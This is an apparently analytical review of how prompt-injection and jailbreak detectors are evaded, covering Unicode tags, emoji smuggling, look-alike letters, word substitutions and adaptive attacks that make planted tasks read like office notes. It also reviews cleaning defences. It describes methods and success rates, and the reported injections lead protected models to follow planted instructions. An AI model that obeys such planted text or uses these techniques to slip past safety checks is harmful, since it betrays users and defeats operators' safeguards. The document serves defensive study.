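The 14 and 15 injections in the last row (roughly one in six) may include some that evaded the detector and worked before they were reworded, although Biswas presents them all as results of the rewording. In a larger test of 210 injections in their original wording, with the same protected model, 23% got past Prompt Guard 2 and worked, and 29% did so with Protect AI's detector. Rewording every attack therefore seems to have lowered overall success. Rewording helps an attacker only with injections that the detector would otherwise have caught, and Biswas does not count those separately.

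The successes were also concentrated in mild attacks. Nine of the 15 against Protect AI's detector told the model to put emojis in its answer, which is different from emoji smuggling. None of the reworded attacks that asked for misinformation worked. These differences are uncertain because there were only 13 injections of each type, and Biswas expects a more persistent search to do better.

### Why cleaning the text does not help

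Character cleaning works because an altered letter has a correct form. A program can delete a zero-width space or convert a Cyrillic а to a Latin a without knowing what the sentence means. "Keyboard" has no such form to restore, because it is spelled correctly and may be the word the writer intended. Software that turned every synonym into one standard word would damage harmless text and might change an honest user's request. A spelling checker could undo some of the misspellings that DeepWordBug and Pruthi introduce, but not the other substitutions.

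Surrounding text can also lower a detector's score for an unchanged instruction. Biswas gave the second version of Protect AI's detector a set of harmless-sounding instructions, which scored 0.523 on average alone and 0.070 inside an ordinary document. Meaningless padding of the same length did not have this effect, so the drop came from the document's harmless content. Prompt Guard 2 scored the instructions close to zero both alone and inside a document. The test text contained no odd characters for either detector to clean.

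### Attacks that adapt to the detector

The eight methods follow fixed recipes. By contrast, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against attackers who adapt to each defence and have plenty of time. Four of the defences were detectors: Protect AI's, Prompt Guard 2, Google's hosted Model Armor, and PIGuard, another small fine-tuned classifier. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, did not test Azure Prompt Shields, NVIDIA's detector or Lakera's.

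The tests used 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark Meta also used. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the planted task, so the rates count only attacks that both got past the detector and got the model to comply. A language model wrote the planted text and revised it using the detector's score and verdict, with up to 800 attempts per scenario.

| Detector | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
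|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |

In the first row, the baseline without a detector, the adaptive attack eventually worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro in every scenario, so most of the 94% success rate with Prompt Guard 2 reflects the model's own weakness. The detector blocked about six in a hundred attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. With GPT-5 Mini, Prompt Guard 2 made no difference. Attacks on that model appear to have succeeded more often with Protect AI's detector than without one, but Nasr and colleagues left out some scenarios for that detector, and results vary from one search to the next.

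The detectors did slow the attacker down. The median number of attempts before the first success on Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 13 without a detector to 21 with Prompt Guard 2, 30 with Protect AI's detector and 46 with PIGuard. An automated attacker can easily make that many attempts, but a service could hinder the attack by blocking accounts after several flagged prompts.

PIGuard resisted the attacks best, but with it the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74%. Protect AI's detector reduced task completion just as much and gave less protection. Prompt Guard 2 barely affected the agent's ordinary tasks but stopped few attacks. It prevented 81.2% of AgentDojo attacks in Meta's own tests, but those attacks were recorded beforehand and could not adapt to the detector.

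The search sometimes tried misspellings and encodings, but many of its successful texts read like routine office notes, with the planted task presented as a normal step in a procedure. Nasr and colleagues say a detector could not flag such text without also flagging many more harmless documents, but they still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks.

People did better than the automated search. More than 500 participants competed for prizes on a selection of the same tasks and defences. In each of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one participant succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. The participants did not know which detector they faced, or whether there was one.

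## Protect AI and NVIDIA: what changed between versions

Hackett and colleagues tested both of Protect AI's open detectors on the same altered injections. On average, character alterations got 77.32% of the injections past the first version and 20.26% past the second. Both versions started from the same base model, Microsoft's DeBERTa-v3-base, so they presumably share a tokenizer. Any difference therefore comes mainly from training.

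### Training data and Protect AI's own test

Laiyer AI, the start-up behind the free security toolkit LLM Guard, trained the first version. LLM Guard began using it on 25 November 2023, according to Protect AI's *Changelog*. Protect AI (2024) announced in January that it had bought Laiyer AI, and it moved LLM Guard to the second version on 23 April 2024.

Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection* says the first version was trained on prompts from public collections, about 30% injections and 70% ordinary prompts. It warns that the detector might do badly on styles of text missing from that data.

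For the second version, Protect AI built a new dataset restricted to English prompt injections and tried more than 20 training configurations. The company says this version is more accurate and responds to community feedback. It based some injections on research papers and security competitions, so the data may have included odd spellings, but it does not say it set out to improve detection of altered text. The second version came out almost eleven months before Mindgard reported the weakness to Protect AI in March 2025, so it cannot have been a response to that report.

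In Protect AI's own test, on 20,000 prompts from collections it had not used in training, accuracy rose only from 94.8% to 95.25% between versions. The table compares that test with the results of Hackett and colleagues. Protect AI does not publish false positive rates, so the ones given here are calculated from its accuracy, precision and recall figures.

| Measure | First version | Second version |
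|---|---|---|
| Attacks missed in Protect AI's test | 0.4% | 0.26% |
| Harmless prompts flagged in Protect AI's test | About 10% | About 9% |
| Attacks missed by Hackett and colleagues' count, ordinary spelling | 61.69% | 15.85% |
| Injections missed after character alterations | 77.32% | 20.26% |
| Injections missed after word substitutions | 95.18% | 67.87% |

The first version missed one attack in 250 in Protect AI's own test and more than six in ten in the test by Hackett and colleagues. The most likely reason for the gap is that Protect AI's test prompts resembled its training data, even though they came from different collections. The second version did better in the outside test, possibly because it had trained on some of the prompts used there. Protect AI says the new dataset includes 22 public collections but names only seven.

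### How much of the fall comes from better detection in general

Between the versions, average evasion by character alterations fell by 57 percentage points, and the share of normally spelled attacks that went undetected fell by 46 points. Only the 11-point difference reflects better resistance to altered text.

By another calculation, resistance to the alterations explains more of the improvement. This calculation estimates the share of attacks caught in ordinary spelling that the alterations hide. That share was about 41% for the first version ((77.32 − 61.69) / 38.31) and about 5% for the second ((20.26 − 15.85) / 84.15). If it had stayed at 41%, the second version's average evasion rate would have been about 50%. Better detection in general would then explain 27 points of the 57-point drop, or just under half.

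Both calculations assume that the detection rates for ordinary spelling apply to the altered injections, but those rates seem to include 174 jailbreaks that the researchers removed before altering the rest. In the separate jailbreak test, the first version still caught about three quarters of the jailbreaks after word substitution. If it also caught three quarters of the 174, it must have missed about 75% of the true injections before anyone altered them. Character alterations would then have raised that figure by only about two points, and nearly all of the second version's improvement would come from better detection in general.

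So general detection probably accounts for between half and nearly all of the fall. Both detectors are still available, so rerunning them on the 476 injections in ordinary spelling would settle the question.

The second version may also have learned to treat strange text as suspicious. It missed between 4% and 9% of the altered injections, excluding emoji smuggling and Unicode tags, compared with 15.85% of attacks in ordinary spelling. Removing the jailbreaks could explain the difference, because the second version is not meant to catch them. But odd characters may also have raised some injections' scores above the detection threshold, as zero-width characters apparently did with Azure Prompt Shields in 2024.

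### What the second version left open

Emoji smuggling evaded both versions every time, and Unicode tags also remained effective. The five detectors missed an average of 90.15% of injections hidden in tags, so the second version must have missed at least 50.75%, even if the other four missed them all.

Word substitutions still evaded the second version in 67.87% of attempts, 27 points lower than for the first version. The evasion rate for attacks in ordinary spelling fell more, by 46 points. After the new training, the detector therefore recognised many more injections, but it still relied on particular words to do so. By the same calculation as before, substitutions hid about 62% of the attacks it would otherwise have caught, compared with 87% for the first version.

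### The invisible-text scanner in LLM Guard

Protect AI's defence against hidden text is a separate scanner, one of a series of checks that LLM Guard runs. In early 2024 Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, showed that GPT-4 could follow instructions written in Unicode tags inside pasted text. Protect AI's *Advancing LLM Adoption and Enhancing Security Against Invisible Prompt Injections* (2024) describes how the company repeated the demonstration and then built a scanner for such text. The changelog dates the scanner to January 2023, evidently a misprint for 2024, since the entry comes between those for December 2023 and February 2024.

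When Protect AI repeated the test, OpenAI's service ignored hidden text that came with visible text but still followed a prompt made up entirely of hidden characters. Protect AI considered the problem largely solved at OpenAI, Mistral and Bedrock, Amazon's service for running language models. But in Trend Micro's later tests on Bedrock, one model followed hidden instructions in 87.5% of attempts.

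Protect AI's *Invisible Text Scanner* lists four Unicode categories that the tool detects and removes: format characters, control characters, private-use characters and unassigned codes. Tag characters and the common zero-width characters are format characters, so the scanner should remove both. Removing tag characters before classification would probably have lowered the second version's average evasion rate of 20.26% by 4 to 8 percentage points.

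The scanner's list does not include non-spacing marks, the category that contains the variation selectors used in emoji smuggling. As documented, the scanner therefore does not cover the one alteration that evaded every detector. Adding the whole category would damage ordinary text, because it also contains vowel signs in languages such as Hindi and Thai, and accents stored separately from their letters. A narrower rule could remove only unusual runs of variation selectors.

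The original list also disallowed line breaks and tabs, which are control characters, so Protect AI had to change the scanner in April 2024 to allow them.

Developers must select the scanner and send its cleaned copy of the text to the protected model. The scanner does not address look-alike letters, digits or changed words. In March 2024 Protect AI also added a scanner for gibberish, which might catch reversed or upside-down text. Two months later the company raised that scanner's threshold to reduce false positives, which probably also made altered attacks less likely to trigger it. The changelog records no test of either scanner on altered attacks.

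### LLM Guard under Palo Alto Networks

Protect AI released the last version of LLM Guard on 19 May 2025, about two months after Mindgard's report. The release fixed two scanners that redact text and changed how the toolkit calculates risk scores. The changelog lists no change for altered characters or reworded attacks.

Palo Alto Networks (2025) completed its purchase of Protect AI on 22 July and said Protect AI's technology would be a cornerstone of Prisma AIRS, its commercial product for securing AI. According to GovConWire, the March 2026 version of Prisma AIRS added ways to find AI agents in a company's systems and test them for weaknesses. Prisma AIRS may use a different classifier from the free detectors, so their evasion rates don't show how easily it can be evaded.

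Ben (2026), in *LLM Guard Is Archived*, dates the free toolkit's closure on GitHub to 9 July 2026. He writes for Grepture, which sells a competing product, but the closure is not in doubt. Cankurt, in *LLM Guard*, reports Protect AI's statement that it no longer maintains the toolkit or its models on Hugging Face. Developers can still install both, but Protect AI is unlikely to fix the gaps that remain in the second version.

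### How NVIDIA's detector classifies an embedding

NVIDIA's NeMo jailbreak detector has no second version to compare. Its design, an unchanged embedding model followed by a random forest, came from Galinkin and Sablotny's comparison of several methods.

The simplest method stored the embeddings of known jailbreaks and harmless prompts in a database. It classified a new prompt by checking whether the most similar stored prompts were jailbreaks or harmless. The researchers also trained neural networks and two types of decision-tree classifier, using embeddings from four models. A random forest with embeddings from a model by the data company Snowflake gave the best balance of missed attacks and false alarms.

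Each tree in a random forest is trained on a random sample of the training prompts and uses random selections of the embedding's numbers. A tree might first check whether one number is above 0.03, with each result determining the next check, until it classifies the prompt. This randomness makes the trees differ, so their errors partly cancel out when they vote. The Snowflake model can process 8,192 tokens at once, compared with 512 for Meta's and Protect AI's detectors.

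Galinkin and Sablotny tested the forest on three sets of prompts in ordinary spelling. The comparison below is with Meta's first Prompt Guard.

| Test set | Jailbreaks missed, NVIDIA | Harmless prompts flagged, NVIDIA | Jailbreaks missed, Meta | Harmless prompts flagged, Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held back from NVIDIA's training data | 21.9% | 0.9% | 12.2% | 19.7% |
| ToxicChat | 81.3% | 0.2% | 18.7% | 2.0% |
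| JailbreakHub | 4.4% | 0.4% | 4.5% | 50.7% |

The low false positive rates of NVIDIA's random forest are an advantage for developers, but its detection rate varied greatly between test sets. Galinkin and Sablotny call JailbreakHub the most realistic set, but they credit it to the same 2024 study that supplied most of their training prompts, so the training data probably included some of JailbreakHub's jailbreaks. On ToxicChat, which came from a different study, the forest missed four in five jailbreaks. This suggests that it detects jailbreaks similar to its training examples much better than unfamiliar ones.

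The results also depended on the embedding model. A random forest using one of NVIDIA's own embedding models missed only 29.7% of the ToxicChat jailbreaks but flagged 14.3% of the harmless prompts in JailbreakHub. NVIDIA's model card lists both that embedding model and Snowflake's, but the input size it specifies, 768 numbers, matches only Snowflake's.

### Why altered jailbreaks got past it

In the 2025 experiment, NVIDIA's detector caught 68 of the 78 unaltered jailbreaks (87.17%), almost as many as Azure Prompt Shields, which caught 70.

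Character alterations evaded NVIDIA's detector 72.54% of the time on average, compared with 60.15% for Azure's. Some of the NVIDIA evasions used the ten jailbreaks that its detector had missed before they were altered. After adjusting for such jailbreaks in both detectors, between 69% and 81% of attempts to disguise a detectable jailbreak succeeded against NVIDIA's, compared with 56% to 65% against Azure's.

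The detector's design offers a likely explanation. Snowflake built the embedding model to find relevant passages in ordinary text, so unfamiliar tokens can give an altered jailbreak an embedding unlike that of the original. The forest then has to classify an embedding that resembles few of its training examples. Because those examples included almost ten harmless prompts for every jailbreak, many trees probably label an unfamiliar embedding harmless. This would also help explain why the detector raises so few false alarms. Galinkin and Sablotny cite "Bad Characters" in their account of earlier attacks but did not test altered spelling.

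Word substitutions evaded NVIDIA's detector in 65.22% of attempts, compared with 12.98% for Azure's. The fixed cut-offs in NVIDIA's decision trees may partly explain the gap, but the attack programs also had more information to use against NVIDIA's detector, which returns a score between −1 and 1 with each verdict. Hiding the score from an application's users would not remove this advantage, because attackers can download the detector and run it themselves.

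The same design means that retraining takes relatively little compute. NVIDIA could add altered jailbreaks to the training data and rebuild only the forest, without changing the much larger embedding model. That would help where the altered text still produces a recognisable embedding, but not with characters that the embedding model discards.

### NVIDIA's updates to late 2026

NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for the hosted form of the detector list two versions. Version 1.0.0 introduced the service, and version 1.10.1 added support for two newer types of NVIDIA graphics processor. Neither entry mentions altered characters, word substitutions or a retrained classifier, although Mindgard named NVIDIA in 2025 as one of the companies that acknowledged its findings.

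In September 2025, the Hugging Face page for NVIDIA's *NemoGuard-JailbreakDetect* showed only three recorded changes. Its downloadable files were about nine months old, so they predated the publication of the evasion rates. NVIDIA has since documented a version of the random forest classifier in ONNX, a standard file format for trained models, in place of the earlier Python format. Converting the file changes how software loads the classifier but does not retrain it.

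In September 2026, NVIDIA's *NemoGuard JailbreakDetect Overview* still described a random forest that uses the same Snowflake embeddings. NVIDIA could have retrained the forest without changing that description, but none of its listed updates gives a reason to expect lower evasion rates than in 2025.

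## Lakera Guard and tests across many products

Lakera Guard is a hosted service, like Azure Prompt Shields. According to mozilla.ai's documentation page *Lakera Guard*, it checks for prompt injections, jailbreaks, harmful content and personal data. It returns one overall verdict and can add a breakdown by type of check. Hackett and colleagues did not include it among the six detectors they tested in 2025, so none of their evasion rates applies to it.

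No evasion rate for homoglyphs or zero-width characters against Lakera Guard appears to have been published, so its resistance to two of the most studied kinds of character injection is unknown. Two independent benchmarks of the product included encoded and otherwise disguised text, but mixed it with other kinds of attack.

### Lakera Guard in early 2025

*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) reports tests from January and February 2025 that compared general language models with five specialised products: Lakera Guard, Protect AI's LLM Guard, Meta's Prompt Guard, WhyLabs' LangKit and NVIDIA's NeMo. It gives no version number for Lakera Guard. The NeMo product was GPT-3.5 with an elaborate prompt, not the random forest that Hackett and colleagues tested.

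The benchmark began with 990 plain prompts, split evenly among harmless, borderline and harmful. The researchers then disguised these prompts to make more than 5,000 others. Of the disguised harmful prompts, 3,557 used stories or role-play, 548 used "syntactic" changes, and a language model wrote the other 60.

The syntactic group includes alterations that keep the original letters, such as reversing the text or inserting special characters, and others that encode the whole prompt, such as base-64 and a simple letter cipher. It also includes an unspecified "Unicode" change. The paper doesn't mention homoglyphs or zero-width characters. It reports the syntactic prompts as a single group, so its results cannot separate the effect of altered letters from that of encodings.

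Lakera Guard caught 77.8% of the disguised harmful prompts and 66.5% of the plain ones, and wrongly flagged 10.1% of the harmless prompts. The paper's summary table appears to have swapped the two detection rates, since 66.5% matches the average of Lakera's results on plain requests in eleven categories. The 77.8% is a poor measure of how well Lakera detects altered text, because the syntactic group has a weight of only 19% in that figure, so a detector that missed every prompt in the group could still have scored 81%.

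Mariaccia and colleagues found that specialised products often recognised familiar jailbreaks but missed harmful requests in unfamiliar forms. They cite LLM Guard and Prompt Guard, not Lakera Guard, as examples of products that failed on encodings such as base-64.

### Detection and false positives in 2026

Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) tested 33 systems from 17 developers in *BELLS-O*, a successor to that benchmark. They state that they are not guardrail vendors, and a grant from the UK AI Security Institute supported the work. Five of the systems were dedicated jailbreak or prompt-injection detectors: Lakera Guard, LLM Guard, PIGuard and the two sizes of Prompt Guard 2. Azure Prompt Shields and NVIDIA's random forest were not among them.

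The researchers built a jailbreak set by disguising 720 plain requests. About two thirds of the resulting prompts alter the language or symbols, for instance by encoding the text, splitting sensitive words or drawing letters as ASCII art. The "encoding" group lumps together digit-for-letter substitution, base-64, a letter cipher, Morse code and Braille. None of the groups uses homoglyphs or zero-width characters.

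The table shows how often Lakera Guard, in its default configuration, flagged harmful and harmless prompts. BET is a tool that combines several disguises in one prompt, and WildJailbreak is a public collection of prompts.

| Prompts | Attacks or harmful requests flagged | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 89.6% | 20.3% |
| Researchers' own jailbreak set | 85.7% | 53.6% |
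| BET | 98.8% | 95.9% |
| WildJailbreak | 99.0% | 96.2% |
| Prompt injections, average of two public sets | 95.6% | 14.4% |

Lakera Guard missed about 1% of attacks on BET and WildJailbreak, but it also flagged almost every harmless prompt. Its low evasion rate on these sets therefore does not show that it can tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

Part of the problem is how Waibl and colleagues define a false positive. Their benchmark is about harmful intent, so they count a harmless request as harmless even if it is worded like a jailbreak. A jailbreak detector is meant to detect that wording, and a vendor could reasonably argue that it should flag such a request. Flagging it would often be correct under Meta's definition for Prompt Guard 2. The BET figure also depends on a single harmless sentence, which the tool disguised in 836 ways.

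This dispute doesn't apply to undisguised requests. Lakera Guard flagged about one in five of the harmless ones, which would be a serious nuisance in most applications. Some of these false alarms may have come from its harmful-content check, one of several checks the product runs at once.

Lakera Guard caught more plain harmful requests in 2026 than in 2025 (89.6% against 66.5%), but it also flagged twice the share of harmless ones. A more sensitive setting would raise both rates. But the two benchmarks used different prompts, so the change may not reflect an update.

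Lakera Guard tends to flag unusual text, so it might also catch many attacks containing homoglyphs or zero-width characters. Testing this would require both attacks and harmless text containing these characters.

### Fifteen content filters and altered spelling

The evidence on altered spelling is much more detailed for open guard models that look for harmful content. Bassani and Sanchez (2025), in *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, tested 15 models at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The models included six versions of Llama Guard from Meta and NVIDIA, four of Granite Guardian from IBM and two of ShieldGemma from Google, but no closed commercial products. Llama Guard models accounted for 87% of guard-model downloads from Hugging Face at the time.

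These models mostly classify requests and answers as harmful or harmless, whereas Prompt Guard and similar detectors look for attempts to override instructions. A content filter would be right to pass a planted product recommendation, since the text itself is harmless. The study's miss rates therefore do not measure how easily a prompt injection gets through.

Bassani and Sanchez used 100 clearly unsafe prompts and 100 safe ones. They put one typo in each keyword, disguised the keywords in six ways, encoded whole prompts in three codes, and rewrote the unsafe prompts by hand using euphemisms and hints. They also tried four families of attack that researchers or internet users developed against language models themselves.

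Llama Guard 3 8B, the most downloaded model, missed 1% of the unsafe prompts in ordinary spelling. Bassani and Sanchez then altered the prompts in several ways and counted a prompt as missed if any of its altered versions got through. The miss rate rose to 20% with five kinds of typing error and to 32% with six ways of disguising keywords. An attacker who could try only one alteration would succeed less often.

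Granite Guardian seemed to resist these keyword changes, missing at most 7% of the unsafe prompts under any of them. The results on safe prompts explain many of these findings.

| Change | Granite Guardian 3.1 8B, unsafe prompts missed | Granite Guardian 3.1 8B, safe prompts flagged | Llama Guard 3 8B, unsafe prompts missed | Llama Guard 3 8B, safe prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
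| Spaces between the letters of keywords | 1% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Look-alike digits in keywords | 0% | 92% | 10% | 21% |
| Vowels removed from keywords | 0% | 49% | 22% | 2% |
| Whole prompt in a letter cipher | 21% | 74% | 74% | 3% |
| Whole prompt in Morse code | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Whole prompt as character numbers | 0% | 100% | 71% | 48% |

Granite Guardian caught every unsafe prompt with digits in its keywords, but it also flagged 92% of the safe ones, apparently because it had learned to treat such spelling as a sign of harm. Its verdict on coded text depended almost entirely on the code. It flagged every prompt written as character numbers and none written in Morse, whether the original was safe or unsafe. Llama Guard 3 8B flagged safe prompts written as character numbers more often than unsafe ones.

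Spaces between letters were the exception, as both models in the table still caught at least 97% of the unsafe prompts and flagged none of the safe ones. The same kind of change had defeated Meta's first Prompt Guard almost every time, but the comparison is loose. Bassani and Sanchez spaced out only the keywords, which left the rest of each sentence readable. Their two models also have about 8 billion parameters, roughly a hundred times as many as the core of Prompt Guard, and began as general language models whose training data probably included such spelling.

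Results from the four families of attack also suggest that some models are less robust than they appear. One family hides a request inside nested stories. Granite Guardian 3.1 8B missed no more than 2% of the unsafe requests in the published version of this attack. After the researchers reworded the stories but kept their logic, it missed 52%. They concluded that its training data may have included the original attack or something close to it.

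Another attack adds a meaningless ending to the prompt, which a program chooses using the guard model's internal values. A single added token got unsafe prompts past the 15 guard models 44.5% of the time on average. With four tokens, every model missed at least 81% of the unsafe prompts. The attack needs access to the model's files, so it applies directly to open models. The study did not measure whether a protected model would have complied with any of these prompts.

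*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) also found that good results on published prompts can be misleading. It tested ten open guard models on 1,445 prompts. The best, Qwen3Guard-8B from Alibaba, classified 91.0% of the public benchmark prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new prompts. Its overall accuracy of 85.3% implies that about a tenth of the prompts were new, so the 33.8% figure is based on roughly 145 prompts.

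Young suggests that the model's training data may have included the public prompts. The new prompts may also have been harder. In the 2026 benchmark, more than half of the plain harmful requests were newly written, and a version of the same model caught 94.9% of the whole set with no false positives, so new wording alone does not seem to be enough to evade the model.

### Small detectors and general language models

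A developer can also use a general language model to check each prompt before the protected model receives it. Such a model can often read codes and odd spellings that a small classifier cannot. In the 2025 benchmark, GPT-4 caught 86.8% of the disguised harmful prompts and 86.6% of the plain ones, and wrongly flagged 1.5% of the harmless prompts. None of the five specialised products matched GPT-4 overall. However, GPT-4 had helped to label the test prompts, which Mariaccia and colleagues acknowledge may have given it a slight advantage.

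By 2026 the specialised systems had caught up with general models on plain harmful content. Qwen3Guard scored 94.9%, not significantly different from the 93.5% scored by gpt-oss-120b, an open general model from OpenAI. Qwen3Guard also answered in about a quarter of the time. General models were still better on jailbreaks, mainly because they raised fewer false alarms.

The table compares some of the systems that Waibl and colleagues tested on four sets of jailbreaks and two sets of prompt injections. The rates are averages over the sets, and "harmless" in the jailbreak column means harmless requests written like jailbreaks.

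| System | Jailbreaks caught | Harmless flagged, jailbreak sets | Injections caught | Harmless flagged, injection sets | Seconds per prompt | Cost per 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | 95% | 82% | 96% | 14% | 0.21 | Free tier |
| PIGuard | 73% | 59% | 92% | Under 1% | 0.21 | $0.07 |
| LLM Guard | 63% | 50% | 63% | Under 1% | 0.02 | $0.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91% | 16% | 66% | 2% | 1.25 | $1.05 |
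| gpt-oss-120b | 88% | 15% | 69% | 3% | 2.46 | $0.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78% | 14% | 46% | Under 1% | 2.03 | $1.25 |
| Ministral 3B | 74% | 29% | 61% | 13% | 0.44 | $0.04 |

The researchers' own jailbreak set, most of which alters language or symbols, gives the most relevant comparison for disguised text. GPT-5.2 caught 84.4% of the harmful prompts in the set, and Lakera Guard caught 85.7%. But GPT-5.2 flagged 7.8% of the harmless prompts, compared with 53.6% for Lakera Guard. GPT-5.2 took about six times as long per prompt, which may matter in an application that checks every tool result as well as every user message.

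The ranking changes for prompt injections. PIGuard caught more of them than any general model did, with almost no false positives. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model, which uses a narrower definition of an attack, caught about 58%. These tests used fixed prompts, and PIGuard did much worse in tests by Nasr and colleagues, where attackers adapted to it.

The comparison is also unfair to the general models. The researchers asked them only whether a prompt was harmful, and an injection can be an attack without being harmful. They acknowledge that asking about injections might have narrowed the gap. The jailbreak sets put the dedicated detectors at a disadvantage, because flagging a harmless request counted as a false positive even if it was worded like a textbook jailbreak.

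The effect of an instruction's wording on general models is hard to predict. In a separate trial on plain requests, a longer instruction raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy from 74.5% to 84.5% but lowered GPT-5.2's from 93.9% to 86.1%, so a developer would have to test the instruction again after changing models. Some models also fail to give a usable answer, as OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss-20b did on more than a quarter of the jailbreak prompts. The benchmark leaves such cases out of its rates, but an application has to block or pass the prompt.

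Larger or newer models did not reliably catch more attacks. GPT-5.4 raised fewer false alarms than GPT-5.2 but caught fewer jailbreaks. When the researchers drew a prompt's letters as ASCII art, the median general model caught only 10.1% of the attacks, compared with 43.1% for the dedicated detectors. The two detectors that caught most of these attacks also flagged most of the harmless prompts drawn the same way.

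Screening prompts with a second copy of the same general model can help, because models sometimes answer requests that they can identify as harmful. In the 2025 benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30% of such requests and Mistral Large answered more than half. A separate check could have stopped those answers, but it would have required a second call to the model.

### Comparisons by companies that sell detectors

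Many product comparisons come from vendors. Waibl and colleagues cite the AI Guardrails Index, a 2025 comparison of 24 systems that reports speed as well as accuracy. Its publisher, Guardrails AI, sells guardrails, and its products lead most of the categories. The results may still be accurate, but a vendor can favour its product by choosing test prompts that resemble the product's training data.

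Testers can accidentally favour a system even when none of their own products is in the comparison. In the first run of the 2026 benchmark, the small model Ministral 3B scored highest, at about 97%. The researchers had used another Mistral model to write some of the test prompts, and suspected that Ministral was detecting that model's style. After they had those prompts paraphrased, Ministral's score fell to 94%, while the other systems' scores barely changed.

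Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, compared the built-in guardrails of several AI platforms. Palo Alto Networks sells a competing product, Prisma AIRS. The team found that effectiveness varied widely and that the more sensitive guardrails often mistook harmless questions for threats, especially requests to review computer code. Code is full of symbols and unusual strings, so a detector that flags odd-looking text may be particularly troublesome for programmers.

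## Cleaning text and other repairs: what they stop and how to check them

Developers can address these gaps themselves by cleaning incoming text before any detector scores it. They can convert variant characters to standard ones, delete invisible characters and replace look-alike letters with the letters they imitate. Whoever trains the detector can also add altered text to its training examples. Each of these repairs works on only some alterations.

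### One word through three cleaning steps

NFKC is the most thorough of the common Unicode normalisation forms. The table shows what happens to altered versions of "piano" when a program applies only NFKC or only one of the other two cleaning steps.

| Altered word | NFKC | Deleting invisible characters | Mapping look-alike letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| "ｐｉａｎｏ", in wide letters | "piano" | Unchanged | Depends on the table used |
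| "piаno", with a Cyrillic а | Unchanged | Unchanged | "piano" |
| "piano" with a zero-width space inside | Unchanged | "piano" | Unchanged |
| "piáno", with an accent | Unchanged | Unchanged | Usually unchanged |
| "p1ano" | Unchanged | Unchanged | "plano" with Unicode's own table |
| "p i a n o" | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| "piano" in invisible tag characters | Unchanged | Nothing remains | Unchanged |
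| "keyboard" | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |

NFKC splits characters into their parts, replaces variant forms with ordinary equivalents, and then recombines letters with their accents. *Unicode Normalization Forms* (Unicode Consortium, 2026) lists wide letters, superscripts, circled numbers and joined letters such as "ﬁ" among the variants. The Cyrillic а and the zero-width space have no such equivalent, so NFKC leaves both unchanged.

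Removing accents takes a further step, because NFKC recombines letters with their accents. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (Mady, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for AI-written text that separates accents from their letters and deletes the accents before scoring. This is reasonable for English, but in German it would turn "schön" (beautiful) into "schon" (already).

Spaces between letters are harder to remove, because a program has to distinguish them from the spaces between words. Prompt Guard 2 handles them in its tokenizer instead. Reversed text also passes through all three steps unchanged, since it uses ordinary letters in the wrong order.

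Encoded text needs decoding before cleaning can help. In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), a scanner checking text meant for AI agents that make payments detected look-alikes, zero-width characters and wide letters but missed instructions in base-64 or URL encoding. The paper recommends decoding such text first. If the text may have been encoded more than once, it recommends repeating the process until nothing is left to decode, though it did not test this case.

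### Removing or flagging invisible characters

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advises developers to remove tag characters before text reaches the model. Its *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* gives the example of an email assistant that summarises a message, follows an instruction hidden in it and deletes the user's inbox.

A commonly suggested program for removing tag characters goes through the text once. AWS points out that in Java, deleting one tag character can join the fragments on either side of it into a new one. AWS's version repeats the deletion until the text stops changing and also removes stray fragments.

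Developers can also block such text. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails can reject prompts that contain tag characters, but it does not pass on a cleaned version, and AWS recommends checking for false positives on normal traffic. Whether to block or clean the text depends on where it comes from. Rejecting a whole email because of one strange character could lose a legitimate message. Deleting the character lets the assistant continue, but it discards a possible sign of an attack unless the software logs it.

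AWS's code covers only tag characters. A fuller filter could use Unicode's "default ignorable" property, which marks characters that software normally doesn't display. These include tags, common zero-width characters and the variation selectors used in emoji smuggling, which Protect AI's documented scanner does not cover. Deleting every character with this property would remove the hidden text in all three cases, but also some characters that people need.

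Cleaning can almost completely reverse this kind of alteration. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, tested nine detectors that try to tell AI-written text from human writing. After they inserted zero-width characters and then cleaned the documents, 97% were identical to the originals. The other 3% differed because NFKC had also changed characters in the originals. One detector wrongly flagged 98.5% of the altered human texts as AI-written before cleaning and 1.0% after. Detecting attacks is a different task, but cleaning works on the text itself, so it should restore the text equally well for an attack detector.

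### Invisible characters in mass phishing, 2026

Criminals have used the same characters on a large scale against email filters. Microsoft's search for tag characters matched about 21,000 emails on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day. Matches peaked at 2.37 million on 26 February. Weekday use stayed heavy until 15 May, but use almost stopped at weekends, which suggests that scheduled bulk-mailing software sent the messages. About 96% of the matches came from senders with finance-themed domain names.

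In the sample Microsoft examined, the characters only split keywords and held no hidden instructions for AI assistants. Microsoft (2021) had already described phishing emails that broke up keywords with invisible characters. The new elements were tag characters, which research on prompt injection had made well known, and the number of messages.

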